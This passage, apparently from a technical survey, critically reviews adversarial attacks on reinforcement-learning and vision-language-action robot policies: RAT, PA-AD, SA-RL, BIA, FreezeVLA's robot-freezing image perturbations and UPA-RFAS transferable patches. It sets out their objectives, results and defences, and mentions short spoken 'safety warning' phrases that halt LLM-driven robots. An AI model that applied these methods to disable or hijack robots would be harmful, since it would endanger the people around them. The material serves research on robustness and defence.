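On the four manipulation tasks, RAT averages 82%. SA-RL averages 18% with the learned reward and 75% with the true one, so most of RAT's lead disappears when SA-RL has an accurate reward. With the true reward, SA-RL beats RAT on Window Close, where RAT's results varied widely (a standard deviation of 40 points). In the full set of eight manipulation tasks, SA-RL with the true reward also beats RAT on Drawer Open.

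The results look different on the opposite tasks, where RAT averages 97% and true rewards raise SA-RL's average only from 23% to 40%. This comparison is harder to interpret because the paper's main text and appendix differ on which true reward the oracle versions used. According to the main text, it was the reward for the attacker's task.

### Why PA-AD did badly

PA-AD almost never succeeded on the manipulation tasks in the table, even with true rewards. Bai and colleagues attribute the low success rates of both PA-AD and SA-RL to what they call distribution drift. Such attackers learn only from what the victim does under attack. If the victim never comes near the desired behaviour, they collect no examples of it and cannot learn to produce it. RAT's intention policy can reach the relevant states without the victim.

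Later experiments suggest that the weakness depends heavily on the set-up. Yamabe and colleagues ran PA-AD and SA-RL on ten opposite tasks from Meta-World, giving both attacks the true reward for the attacker's task. The victims were trained with PPO, and the budget was 0.3 on standardised observations. The next table shows the victim's average return on the attacker's task for six of the ten.

| Attacker's task | Random noise | PGD imitation | PA-AD | SA-RL | Policy trained for the task |
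|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the window | 947 | 1666 | 4255 | 4505 | 4543 |
| Close the drawer | 1069 | 2891 | 3768 | 4658 | 4868 |
| Press the handle | 1865 | 1994 | 4726 | 4625 | 4546 |
| Unlock the door | 391 | 531 | 3295 | 3421 | 4690 |
| Close the faucet | 897 | 1092 | 1241 | 3409 | 4754 |
| Open the window | 322 | 515 | 493 | 506 | 4508 |

PA-AD nearly reached the ceiling on window closing and slightly exceeded it on handle pressing, but achieved little on the faucet. It can therefore steer a robot arm on some tasks, despite its near-zero scores in the RAT experiments. No attack made the victim open the window, probably because the victim's usual behaviour differs too much from the target.

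The attack in the "PGD imitation" column is given the target policy and uses PGD at each step to make the victim copy it, which is also the aim of RAT's lower level. It did much worse than the planning attacks on most tasks, and Yamabe and colleagues found that in many states the victim's actions stayed far from the target even after PGD had finished. They did not test RAT, whose trained attacker may do better than step-by-step PGD, so the conflict with RAT's high success rates remains unresolved.

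Yamabe and colleagues also criticise RAT for needing the victim's weights, three separate optimisation procedures and usually thousands of preference labels. Their alternative, the Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA), returns to a min-max problem. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the attacked victim's behaviour from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, while the attacker learns by reinforcement learning to make the two indistinguishable. BIA needs no gradients from the victim. With 20 demonstrations per task, it did about as well as SA-RL did with the true reward, and it did nearly as well with four. However, BIA requires someone who can perform the desired behaviour, while the comparisons used by RAT can come from anyone able to recognise it.

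Imitation has a drawback when the victim already does part of what the attacker wants. In one test, the victims were robots that had learned to run at a moderate pace, and the attacker wanted them to run as fast as possible. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL raised the return from 2178 to 4023, while BIA raised it to 3602. The fast policy that BIA was copying scored 3688. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that BIA keeps disturbing a working gait to make it look like the target. RAT's KL objective could have the same effect.

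### What each part of RAT contributes

Bai and colleagues removed one part of RAT at a time and measured the success rate over five runs. They tested the intention policy, the weighting function and the combined behaviour policy, which collects training data from both the intention policy and the attacked victim.

| Task | Full RAT | No weighting function | No combined behaviour policy | No intention policy |
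|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open (manipulation) | 99.1% | 91.3% | 68.0% | 21.7% |
| Drawer Close (manipulation) | 80.9% | 70.2% | 26.0% | 8.0% |
| Faucet Open (opposite) | 84.4% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| Faucet Close (opposite) | 95.1% | 94.1% | 59.1% | 13.0% |

Removing the weighting function also removes the upper level and its hypergradient. The average then falls from 89.9% to 86.4%. Scores fall by 8 and 11 points on the two manipulation tasks and by 1 point on Faucet Close, but rise by 5 points on Faucet Open. Without a measure of the spread between runs, it is unclear whether the difference in averages is more than noise. The two objectives are nearly equal, so we would expect a small effect.

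The intention policy matters far more. The average is 10.7% without it and 52.5% without the combined behaviour policy. Both parts help the attacker gather examples of the desired behaviour, which fits the distribution-drift explanation. RAT's success therefore comes mainly from having a good target to imitate and suitable data to learn from, neither of which requires a second level of optimisation.

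Bai and colleagues also tested the weighting function by recording 100 episodes with each of five attackers, taken from successive stages of training, and comparing the weights. Episodes from different stages formed distinct groups, and the more successful episodes had higher weights. The function had evidently learned to distinguish good episodes from bad ones, but the ablation is the better test of whether this improves the attack.

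### Attacking a Decision Transformer

RAT also works on policies that learned without interacting with an environment. A Decision Transformer learns from recorded episodes and treats control as sequence prediction, choosing each action from the recent history and a desired return. Bai and colleagues attacked publicly available, expert-level Decision Transformers for two simulated robots, Cheetah and Walker. Under attack, the Cheetah ran backwards and did a push-up with its body at 90 degrees, and the Walker balanced on one foot and danced with one leg raised.

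The evidence for these behaviours is a series of images, with no success rate, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. The behaviours also illustrate why preference labels are useful, since few attackers could write a reward function for dancing.

### Training victims to resist

A defender can replace SA-RL with RAT in the alternating training scheme from the SA-RL section. Bai and colleagues call the resulting method RAT-ATLA. They also propose RAT-WocaR, based on an existing defence that estimates, without training an attacker, the worst return an attack could cause. Each cell in the table gives the victim's average return under RAT, PA-AD and SA-RL, in that order.

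| Training | Door Lock | Door Unlock | Faucet Open | Faucet Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-ATLA | 874 / 628 / 503 | 477 / 745 / 623 | 442 / 451 / 504 | 1048 / 1223 / 570 |
| RAT-WocaR | 774 / 527 / 520 | 525 / 647 / 506 | 1223 / 1824 / 1575 | 1369 / 1416 / 3372 |
| PA-ATLA | 491 / 483 / 517 | 398 / 381 / 398 | 438 / 588 / 373 | 661 / 371 / 704 |
| ATLA | 469 / 629 / 583 | 393 / 377 / 385 | 610 / 523 / 495 | 1362 / 688 / 426 |

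RAT-WocaR has the highest worst-case return on all four tasks, though part of this advantage may come from the original WocaR method, which the comparison leaves out. RAT-ATLA has a higher worst-case return than ATLA on three tasks and a lower one on Faucet Open. Bai and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that RAT attacks robust agents more strongly than its rivals do. RAT causes the lowest return in only five of the 16 combinations of task and training method, while SA-RL does so in seven, as might be expected because RAT aims to induce a particular behaviour rather than a low return.

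A more basic difficulty in training against RAT is that the defender has to guess which behaviour the attacker will want. Yamabe and colleagues measured the return their attacks obtained on the attacker's task from victims with various defences. Averaged over the ten tasks, the best attack obtained 3229 from undefended victims, 2849 from ATLA victims and 2453 from PA-ATLA victims, but only 765 from SA-PPO victims. SA-PPO's penalty does not require knowing the attacker's goal, and Yamabe and colleagues prove that limiting changes in the victim's actions also limits what an attacker can gain on any task.

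Yamabe and colleagues weaken the penalty over the course of each episode so that it interferes less with the victim's own task. They weaken it later in the episode because early steps have the most influence on the attacker's gain in their bound. Without an attack, the new victims' returns were 28% higher on average than those of victims trained with SA-PPO. Protection was similar on nine of the ten tasks but failed on drawer closing, where the best attack scored 4860 against the new victims and 4 against SA-PPO's.

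## FreezeVLA: one image that stops a robot under any instruction

RAT needs a learned reward, an intention policy and a trained attacker because most behaviours an attacker might want take many coordinated steps. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to make robots that follow written instructions stand still, which takes no such coordination. The attacker has to fix the image before knowing the instruction, and an image that stops a robot told to open a drawer may have no effect on one told to pick up a bowl. FreezeVLA therefore adds a lower level that searches for instructions under which the robot keeps moving.

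### How a language model moves a robot

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start from a language model that can already process images and train it further on recordings of robots at work. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary) at a time. At each position it gives every token a probability and normally outputs the most likely one. To control a robot this way, developers have to express movements as tokens.

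*OpenVLA* (2024) represents each action of the robot arm as seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins, ignoring the most extreme 1% of the training data at either end, and reassigns the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary to stand for these bins. The model outputs seven such tokens, the arm makes the small movement they encode, and the cycle repeats with a new camera image about six times a second.

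Other models plan several steps at once, in an action chunk. SpatialVLA predicts four steps together and uses three tokens per step, so each chunk has 12 tokens, according to *SCALE* (2026). *FAST* (2025) compresses a chunk much as JPEG compresses a photograph. It converts each series of movements into frequencies, rounds the results and merges common combinations into single tokens. The number of tokens then varies from chunk to chunk, so the model has to mark where each one ends.

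It does so with the end-of-sequence token, which language models also use to finish a reply. If this token comes first, the chunk is empty and the robot has nothing to carry out. Wang and colleagues call any token that enforces inaction a freeze token. For SpatialVLA and π0, two of the three models they attack, it is the end-of-sequence token. For OpenVLA, they use what they call a special "do nothing" token. The OpenVLA paper mentions only movement bins, so this is probably the bin for a movement close to zero. It is also unclear how one such token stops the arm, since each OpenVLA action consists of seven tokens.

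OpenVLA can freeze even without an attacker. Some of the demonstrations for the LIBERO benchmark contained steps with no movement. A model trained on these demonstrations could freeze indefinitely, so *OpenVLA* recommends filtering those steps out.

The third victim, which Wang and colleagues call π0, is probably π0-fast. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) distinguishes π0, which outputs continuous numbers, from π0-fast, which outputs FAST tokens. Wang and colleagues list their model as having continuous outputs, but their attack needs it to produce an end-of-sequence token. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks that shares two authors with *FreezeVLA*, reports the same results under the name π0-fast.

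This difference affects how widely the attack applies. *DRIFT* (2026) describes π0 and its successor π0.5 as the most prominent of a family of models that produce continuous actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. These models have no freeze token, so the attacker would need a different objective, such as making the predicted movement close to zero.

### Why an attacker might want a robot to stop

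The attacker in FreezeVLA has the model's weights and can shift every pixel of the camera image within the budget, but cannot read or change the instruction. Wang and colleagues argue that inaction can be as harmful as a wrong movement, for example during surgery or when a vehicle stops suddenly. A motionless robot may also seem to have finished its task or to be waiting for the next one, which could delay human intervention.

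Freezing also lets an attacker reuse a perturbation, because a frozen robot keeps its camera view and the same perturbation can work again at the next step. If an attack instead makes the arm swing the wrong way, the view can change, and a perturbation computed for the old view may no longer work. An attacker who freezes the robot would not need to solve the planning problem that SA-RL and PA-AD were built for, because the robot stays in nearly the same state. However, this argument assumes that nothing else in the scene moves, and the experiments do not follow the robot over time.

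### The loop and its objective

The image is the upper-level variable and the wording of the instructions is the lower-level one. FreezeVLA starts from 20 reference instructions of the form "What action should the robot take to …?" and then runs the following loop:

1. In each instruction, use the gradient to find the word with the most influence on the freeze token, and swap it for a synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Keep the swap unless it makes freezing more likely.
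2. Repeat this ten times, which gives a set of "hard" instructions.
3. Add up the image gradients for all 20 hard instructions, move every pixel one step in the direction that makes freezing more likely, and clip the result to the budget.
4. Go back to the first step with the new image and the hard instructions, for 100 rounds in all.

Wang and colleagues print the objective as

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{p^\star\in\mathrm{Syn}(p)}\ \sum_{p^\star\in\mathcal P^\star}L\big(x',p^\star\big),$$

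where $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ the attacked one, $\mathrm{Syn}(p)$ the set of rewordings of instruction $p$, and $\mathcal P^\star$ the set of hard instructions. The loss $L$ is low when the freeze token is likely. The same symbol, $p^\star$, serves as the variable of the maximum and as the index of the sum, so the formula cannot be read literally. The algorithm hardens each instruction separately and then adds up the losses, which corresponds to

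$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{20}\ \max_{p_i'\in\mathrm{Syn}(p_i)}L(x',p_i').$$

This objective takes the worst case over the wordings of each instruction, then sums over the instructions. A strict worst case would replace the sum with a second maximum, and the min-max attack on image classifiers comes closer to that.

As in the two-target example, the two objectives can lead to different solutions. Take $L$ to be the negative logarithm of the freeze token's probability, and suppose one image has a loss of 0.1 under nineteen instructions and 5 under the twentieth, while another has a loss of 0.5 under all twenty. The sums are 6.9 and 10, so FreezeVLA would choose the first image, even though the freeze token's probability is below 1% under the twentieth instruction. Minimising the largest loss would select the second image, which gives the freeze token a probability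 of 61% under every instruction. The freeze token would then always be the most likely one, so the robot would always freeze.

In practice, the sum may work better than this example suggests. With a logarithmic loss, the size of each instruction's gradient with respect to the freeze token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability. An instruction under which that probability is already 99% contributes a gradient of size 0.01, and one at 10% contributes 0.9. Unlike averaging in the classifier experiments, the sum therefore gives little influence to instructions for which the attack already succeeds, without any explicit weights.

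The paper is inconsistent about signs. With $L$ defined as above, the image step should go down the gradient, but the printed update rule and the algorithm both go up it, which would make the robot less likely to freeze. Reading $L$ as the log-probability of freezing fixes the update but leaves the min and max in the formula the wrong way round. The caption of a table of example instructions also calls the image step a maximisation and the word step a minimisation, the opposite of the main text. The prose makes clear that the image step is meant to make freezing more likely and the word step to make it less likely. Success rates far above those of random noise suggest that the code does this.

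### From "scale" to "see cable car"

Wang and colleagues' examples of hard instructions show how the lower level behaves. One instruction begins as "put the bowl on the scale" and becomes "put the bowl on the weighing machine", a fair synonym. In the next round it turns into "consider automobile", then "see car", and finally "put the bowl on the see cable car". Another starts with a metal can inside a wicker hoop and ends with a metal "bum" inside a "wickerwork bankroll".

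This seems to happen because WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and the algorithm does not check which sense fits the sentence. "Weigh" can mean "consider", which can mean "see", and "machine" is an old word for a car. Each round also starts from the previous round's output, so small shifts in meaning add up over up to 1,000 attempted swaps per instruction. The acceptance rule does little to stop this, since it keeps a swap even when the probability of freezing doesn't change.

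The lower level is therefore not really searching for the hardest way to phrase a given request, although the paper's diagram suggests it is. Wang and colleagues say the drift helps by increasing variety, and they may be right, because the image has to work under instructions the attacker has never seen. But if the benefit comes from variety, the search for resistant wording may be unnecessary. A comparison with random synonym swaps would test this, but the paper does not include one.

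### How much min-max adds

The experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Its four suites of ten tasks each cover spatial relations, different objects, different goals, and longer tasks with several stages. The perturbation budget is 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and every attack that updates an image runs for 100 steps with a step size of 1/255.

The reference instructions were either "random", meaning sampled from other datasets, or "generated", meaning that OpenAI's model o3 was given the image and listed actions the robot could take. Some generated instructions are close to the real tasks. For example, o3 listed placing a juice carton into the basket, and one LIBERO task is to pick up the orange juice and place it in the basket. Generated instructions may therefore help because they resemble what the user will ask for. An attacker can legitimately use this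 method, since the image is available.

The next table gives the average success rate over the four suites. The two "multi-prompt" attacks use 20 instructions without rewording them, so they are single-level attacks.

| Attack | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| PGD, one instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% | 13.2% |
| Multi-prompt, random | 49.0% | 92.0% | 25.4% | 55.5% |
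| Multi-prompt, generated | 70.1% | 93.4% | 49.1% | 70.9% |
| FreezeVLA, random | 65.1% | 93.2% | 54.2% | 70.8% |
| FreezeVLA, generated | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% | 76.2% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the average rise of 63 points from PGD to the full method. Most of that rise comes from changing the instructions, not from min-max optimisation. Using 20 random instructions instead of one adds 42 points, and replacing them with generated instructions adds another 15. The lower level contributes the remaining 5. On OpenVLA, plain PGD on 20 random instructions already froze the model in 92% of cases.

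Min-max helps more, on average, when the attacker's instructions are poor. It added 16.1 points on SpatialVLA, 1.2 on OpenVLA and 28.8 on π0 with random instructions, and 3.2, 2.0 and 10.7 with generated ones. Random instructions with min-max and generated instructions without it both reached about 71%, so an attacker could get nearly the same result by asking a language model for 20 sentences as by running the second level of optimisation.

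The gains from the two improvements overlap considerably. From a baseline of 20 random instructions, generation alone adds an average of 15.4 points and min-max alone adds 15.3, but the two together add only 20.7. Wang and colleagues describe the combination as mostly contributing "1 + 1 > 2", but the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains only on OpenVLA, and by less than a point.

Some of the smaller gains could be chance. The paper doesn't report error bars or the number of test images, but nearly all its success rates are multiples of 1/256, so it probably used about 256 images per model and suite. If so, and if the images are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points on SpatialVLA, where min-max gained 3.2 points with generated instructions, and about 1 point on OpenVLA, where it gained 2.0.

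The gain on π0 is too large to be sampling noise, but more than half of it comes from one suite, LIBERO-Spatial. Multi-prompt attacks on that suite reached about 18% with either kind of instruction, and min-max raised this to 41.1% with generated instructions and 46.5% with random ones. So the second level seems to help a lot in some cases where more natural instructions do not. The suite's tasks have long descriptions, such as one about picking up the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin. o3's suggestions are mostly shorter, which may be why they helped so little.

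### Instructions, budget and steps

Wang and colleagues also tested FreezeVLA on SpatialVLA with different numbers of random and generated instructions. With one random instruction, it succeeded 20.0% of the time, the same as PGD, so repeatedly rewording one instruction evidently does not prepare the image for others. With 20 random instructions, the success rate was 65.1%. With generated instructions, it rose from 22.0% for one to 73.3% for 20. Most of the improvement came with the first ten or so instructions.

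The budget had an even larger effect. At 1/255 the attack almost never worked. At 8/255 and 16/255 it succeeded more than 95% of the time on average, and the choice between random and generated instructions made less difference. Similarly, on OpenVLA at 4/255, every attack with 20 instructions scored above 90%, so min-max could improve the result only slightly. Such refinements matter most when the basic attack works only some of the time.

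The attack grew stronger with more image steps, up to about 200, and with more word swaps per round, up to 15 or 20, although raising both to the maximum did not always give the best result. The main comparison used 100 image steps and 10 swaps to limit computation, so FreezeVLA was not at full strength. The multi-prompt attacks may not have been either, because Wang and colleagues did not run them for longer or with more than 20 instructions. It is therefore unknown whether the single-level attack would close the remaining 5-point gap with longer runs or more instructions.

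### What counts as a frozen robot

According to *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), most evaluations of attacks on VLA models either keep the perturbation in place for a whole episode and measure whether the robot completes its task, or measure how far its actions deviate. FreezeVLA is instead scored on single images. For each test image, Wang and colleagues build one perturbation from the reference instructions, give the perturbed image to the model with its original instruction, and measure the share of images that cause what they call "a consistent paralysis state".

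A success rate of 76% therefore does not mean that 76% of robots would stand still until someone intervened. If the robot moves even once, its view changes and the attacker may need a new image. But an attack that fails to freeze the robot at one step might succeed at the next. Measuring the combined effect would require closed-loop tests, in which the model's outputs move the arm and the simulator returns a new image.

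The claim that one image works under any instruction also goes beyond the evidence. Each image was tested under only one instruction that was not used to build it. SpatialVLA's 73.3% could mean that about a quarter of the images never work and the rest are universal, or that every image fails under about a quarter of instructions and none is universal. Testing each image under all ten instructions of its suite would distinguish these possibilities and take little extra compute, since most of the compute goes into building the image.

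Random noise alone "froze" OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases, and in 16.2% on LIBERO-Spatial, presumably because a near-zero movement is sometimes a normal action. PGD's 17.0% on this model is therefore only about 9 points above the rate for random noise, which takes no optimisation. The paper does not give a rate for clean images, which would show how often the model stays still without an attack.

### Later tests and defences

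Li and colleagues' figures for FreezeVLA and PGD almost certainly come from the original paper, so they are not an independent replication. They agree with the original figures to a tenth of a point in all 24 combinations of attack, model and suite. New runs would be very unlikely to match that closely, especially under a stricter definition of success. Li and colleagues define a static attack as successful if the arm stays still "throughout execution", which would be the closed-loop test that the original lacks.

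The benchmark adds a comparison with RoboGCG, an attack that inserts tokens chosen by gradient into the user's instruction. RoboGCG froze OpenVLA in 79% of trials but SpatialVLA in only 7%, and it never worked on π0-fast. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to how each model turns actions into tokens, with OpenVLA's simple bins the easiest to attack. They also tried three attacks on a real robot arm, but not FreezeVLA.

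FreezeVLA spreads tiny changes over the whole camera image, which can't be printed and placed in a room, so a physical version would need a different design. The attacker would have to alter the camera feed itself and know the model's weights. The weights are easier to get for open models such as OpenVLA, whose developers have published them, although a company may have trained its own copy further. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both the white-box assumption and the lack of real-world tests.

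An attacker within earshot may be able to stop a robot without gradients or access to the camera. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) does this by exploiting the model's own caution. According to the summary in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the attacker speaks a phrase of one to five tokens that sounds like a safety warning, and the robot halts in up to 98.3% of attempts. This percentage is not comparable with FreezeVLA's because the systems and the scoring differ.

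Most published defences for VLA models deal with patches, conspicuous patterns that cover a small part of the view. The guarantee in *CertVLA* (2026), for instance, holds only if the visible corruption stays within a limited region of the image, so it does not cover FreezeVLA, which changes every pixel. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses attacked examples to retrain the part of the model that processes images. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such training can carry over to tasks it did not include. On a physical robot, its method raised the success rate under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%. Retraining could in principle also protect against whole-image perturbations, but these results are for patches and do not show whether it would prevent freezing.

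Freezing looks easier to detect than to prevent, at least in models that freeze by producing an empty chunk. Control software could raise an alarm whenever a robot with an unfinished task receives no actions several times in a row. Wang and colleagues suggest that freezing can evade safety monitors because it resembles normal standby, but they did not test any monitor. Even a reliable alarm would not get the robot moving again, and *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that monitors at this late stage may react only after the robot has become unavailable.

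## UPA-RFAS: one patch for robot policies the attacker has never seen

FreezeVLA's attacker needs the victim's weights and access to its camera feed. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to remove both requirements with a method called UPA-RFAS, short for "universal patch attack via robust feature, attention, and semantics". The attacker uses one VLA model they can inspect to compute a patch, a small, conspicuous pattern that someone could print and leave in a robot's view. The same patch is meant to disrupt models the attacker has never seen.

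"Robust" in the name refers to the lower level, which faintly perturbs each image during training to counteract the patch. This trains the patch to work despite the perturbation. UPA-RFAS transfers much better than earlier patches to models related to its surrogate, but the experiments do not show that the lower level contributes to this improvement.

### Earlier patches: UADA, UMA and TMA

The attacks that Lu and colleagues compare against come from Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. OpenVLA's action bins are only about 0.007 wide, so an attack that pushes the model into the neighbouring bin has technically caused an error but hardly moves the arm. Wang and colleagues therefore designed three losses around the movement itself and adapted a fourth from image classifiers as a baseline:

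- UADA (untargeted action discrepancy attack) finds the end of each action number's range that is farther from the correct value. It then pushes the model's average output, weighted by the probability of each bin, towards that end.
- UPA (untargeted position-aware attack) turns the arm's direction of travel away from the correct one. It is unrelated to the "UPA" in UPA-RFAS.
- TMA (targeted manipulation attack) makes the model output a value of the attacker's choice.
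- UMA (untargeted manipulation attack), the baseline, only makes the correct bins less likely.

All four are single-level attacks. Wang and colleagues' algorithm has "inner loops", but these just repeat the update of the same patch.

Each loss depends on the surrogate's predicted actions. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that patches trained this way transfer badly because they overfit to one model's action encoding, which other models do not share.

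### Targeting the features instead

UPA-RFAS leaves the action out of its objective. It targets the features, the numbers into which a vision encoder and a projector convert the image before the language model processes it. Let $z_i$ be the surrogate's features for clean image $i$ and $\tilde z_i$ its features for the patched version. The core objective, which the patch should make as large as possible, is

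$$J_{\text{tr}}=\|\tilde z-z\|_1+\lambda L_{\text{con}},\qquad L_{\text{con}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,\tilde z_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,\tilde z_j)/\tau)} .$$

The first term measures how far the features move, and the second, a contrastive loss, depends on the direction in which they move. The contrastive loss compares features by cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors, and $\tau=0.07$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when each clean image resembles its own patched version more than it resembles the other patched images in the batch.

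Lu and colleagues use batches of two, so each image has only one wrong match. If the similarities are 0.9 for the right match and 0.6 for the wrong one, the loss is about 0.01. It rises to 0.69 when the two similarities are equal and to 4.3 when they are swapped.

The attack can transfer only if a shift in the surrogate's features also shifts the victim's. To check this, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear map from one model's features to the other's, which explained about 65% of the variance ($R^2\approx0.654$). They then assume that the victim's features $f$ are a linear function of the surrogate's features $\hat f$, plus a remainder:

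$$f(x)=\hat f(x)A+e(x),\qquad \|e(\tilde x)-e(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon_E .$$

If the patch shifts the surrogate's features by $\Delta z$, it shifts the victim's by $\Delta g=\Delta z\,A$ plus the change in the remainder. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\Delta g\|_2\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2-\varepsilon_E ,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$, the smallest singular value of $A$, is the smallest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector.

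This guarantee may be too weak to be useful in practice. Suppose there are two features, and the map preserves the first but shrinks the second to a hundredth of its size. A shift of 10 in the first feature carries over in full, but the bound guarantees only 0.1 before subtracting $\varepsilon_E$, because it has to cover the worst direction. Lu and colleagues describe the overlap between the two models as a low-dimensional subspace, which suggests that many directions carry over poorly. They give no value for $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ or $\varepsilon_E$. An $R^2$ of 0.65 does not determine $\varepsilon_E$, because $R^2$ is an average over images and $\varepsilon_E$ must hold for every patched image. Also, a large shift in the victim's features need not change what the robot does.

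### A perturbation that resists the patch

Attacks on image classifiers transfer better when the surrogate has had adversarial training. Lu and colleagues accept the common explanation that robust training makes a network rely on features that other networks also use. The obvious step would be to train a robust VLA model and use it as the surrogate, but they consider this too expensive in data and computation and likely to make the model worse at its tasks. They leave the weights alone and imitate robustness by changing the surrogate's input. For each training image $x$, a perturbation $\sigma$ too faint to notice tries to undo the patch's effect, and the patch $\delta$ then has to succeed in spite of it:

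$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb E_{x,T}\Big[J_{\text{out}}\big(P(x+\sigma^*(x),\delta,T)\big)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \sigma^*(x)\in\arg\min_{\|\sigma\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_\sigma}J_{\text{tr}}\big(P(x+\sigma,\delta,T)\big).$$

Here $P$ pastes the patch onto the image after $T$, a random shift, skew and rotation. Training repeats three steps for 2,000 rounds:

1. Take two images and choose a random placement for the patch.
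2. Start with $\sigma=0$ and take eight PGD steps to lower $J_{\text{tr}}$, with a budget of 2/255.
3. Freeze $\sigma$ and take 50 steps on the patch to raise $J_{\text{out}}$, choosing a new placement each time.

The finished attack uses only the patch and discards $\sigma$.

The paper describes $\sigma$ as confined to the patch's area in one place and as covering the whole image in another. Only the second makes sense, because the formula adds $\sigma$ before pasting the patch, so the patch would cover any perturbation confined to its own area.

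### Why the problem is not strictly min-max

If $J_{\text{out}}$ were the same as $J_{\text{tr}}$, this would be a min-max problem, and the paper first presents it that way. The objective that Lu and colleagues actually optimise for the patch has two more terms:

$$J_{\text{out}}=J_{\text{tr}}+L_{\text{PAD}}+0.5\,L_{\text{PSM}} .$$

PAD stands for "patch attention dominance". A language model's attention weights set how much each word of the instruction draws on each region of the image. PAD compares these weights with and without the patch, using the 30% of instruction tokens that attend most strongly to the clean image. Let $d_p$ be the share of attention that the patch's area gains, $d_o$ the total gain everywhere else, and $m_o$ the largest gain of any single region outside the patch. Averaged over those tokens,

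$$L_{\text{PAD}}=d_p-0.8\max(0,d_o)-\max\big(0,\,0.1-(d_p-m_o)\big).$$

The last term is meant to make the patch gain at least 0.1 more attention than any other region. Attention shares add up to 1, so the rest of the image loses exactly what the patch gains. The middle term's penalty therefore applies only while the patch attracts less attention than the area it covers did before.

PSM, or "patch semantic misalignment", changes what the patch appears to mean. It pulls the average feature of the patch's area, $v$, towards the nearest of several stock phrases $p_k$, such as "pick up" or "left", and pushes it away from the instruction's own representation $t$:

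$$L_{\text{PSM}}=\log\sum_k\exp(v\cdot p_k/0.3)-0.5\,v\cdot t .$$

With these terms in the upper level only, Danskin's theorem no longer covers the whole objective. Writing $R=L_{\text{PAD}}+0.5L_{\text{PSM}}$, the hypergradient is

$$\frac{dJ_{\text{out}}}{d\delta}=\nabla_\delta J_{\text{out}}+\Big(\frac{d\sigma^*}{d\delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\big(\nabla_\sigma J_{\text{tr}}+\nabla_\sigma R\big).$$

If $\sigma^*$ is an exact minimiser of $J_{\text{tr}}$, the $\nabla_\sigma J_{\text{tr}}$ part is zero, for the same reason as in a min-max problem. The $\nabla_\sigma R$ part remains, but Lu and colleagues drop it by freezing $\sigma$, so their patch update is an approximation even when the lower level is solved exactly.

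That omission is probably minor, since removing PAD or PSM altogether changes the results very little. The long gap between updates of $\sigma$ may matter more. With a step size of 0.001, 50 steps can move a patch pixel by roughly 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 13 grey levels out of 255. Meanwhile, $\sigma$ stays tuned to the old patch in one old position, so for much of each round the patch may be training against something closer to faint, fixed noise than to an opponent.

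### How well the patch transfers

Lu and colleagues built one set of patches on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on simulated LIBERO tasks and another on a version trained on BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 recordings of real robots. The paper calls these the "simulated" and "physical" settings, but the labels refer only to the data behind each patch. The success rates for both come from the LIBERO simulator. Each patch covers 5% of the image.

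The table compares attacks on three kinds of victim model. OpenVLA-oft is OpenVLA with a newer fine-tuning recipe that makes it faster and more accurate, and it has a separate model for each of LIBERO's four suites. OpenVLA-oft-w is a single model trained on all four. π0 differs from OpenVLA in both architecture and training data. The table gives the share of tasks the robot completed over 400 attempts, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For each rival attack, it shows the stronger of two versions.

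| Victim, source of the patch | No patch | UMA | UADA | TMA | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w, simulated | 98.25% | 45.50% | 41.25% | 51.50% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-oft-w, physical | 98.25% | 80.25% | 65.00% | 81.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft, simulated | 97.00% | 60.75% | 61.00% | 74.50% | 43.50% |
| OpenVLA-oft, physical | 97.00% | 87.50% | 84.50% | 90.00% | 61.50% |
| π0, simulated | 92.00% | 89.25% | 88.50% | 89.25% | 86.00% |
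| π0, physical | 92.00% | 89.00% | 89.00% | 90.25% | 83.50% |

On the OpenVLA victims, UPA-RFAS beats the best rival by between 17 and 36 points, far too large a lead to be chance. The lead is specific to transfer. On the surrogate itself, the strongest UADA patch cut success to zero, and UPA-RFAS did slightly less damage. The lead also varies across tasks. In the fourth row, UPA-RFAS cut success on long tasks to 27%, while no rival got it below 80%. On the suite with different goals, UADA did better, cutting success to 61% compared with 76% for UPA-RFAS.

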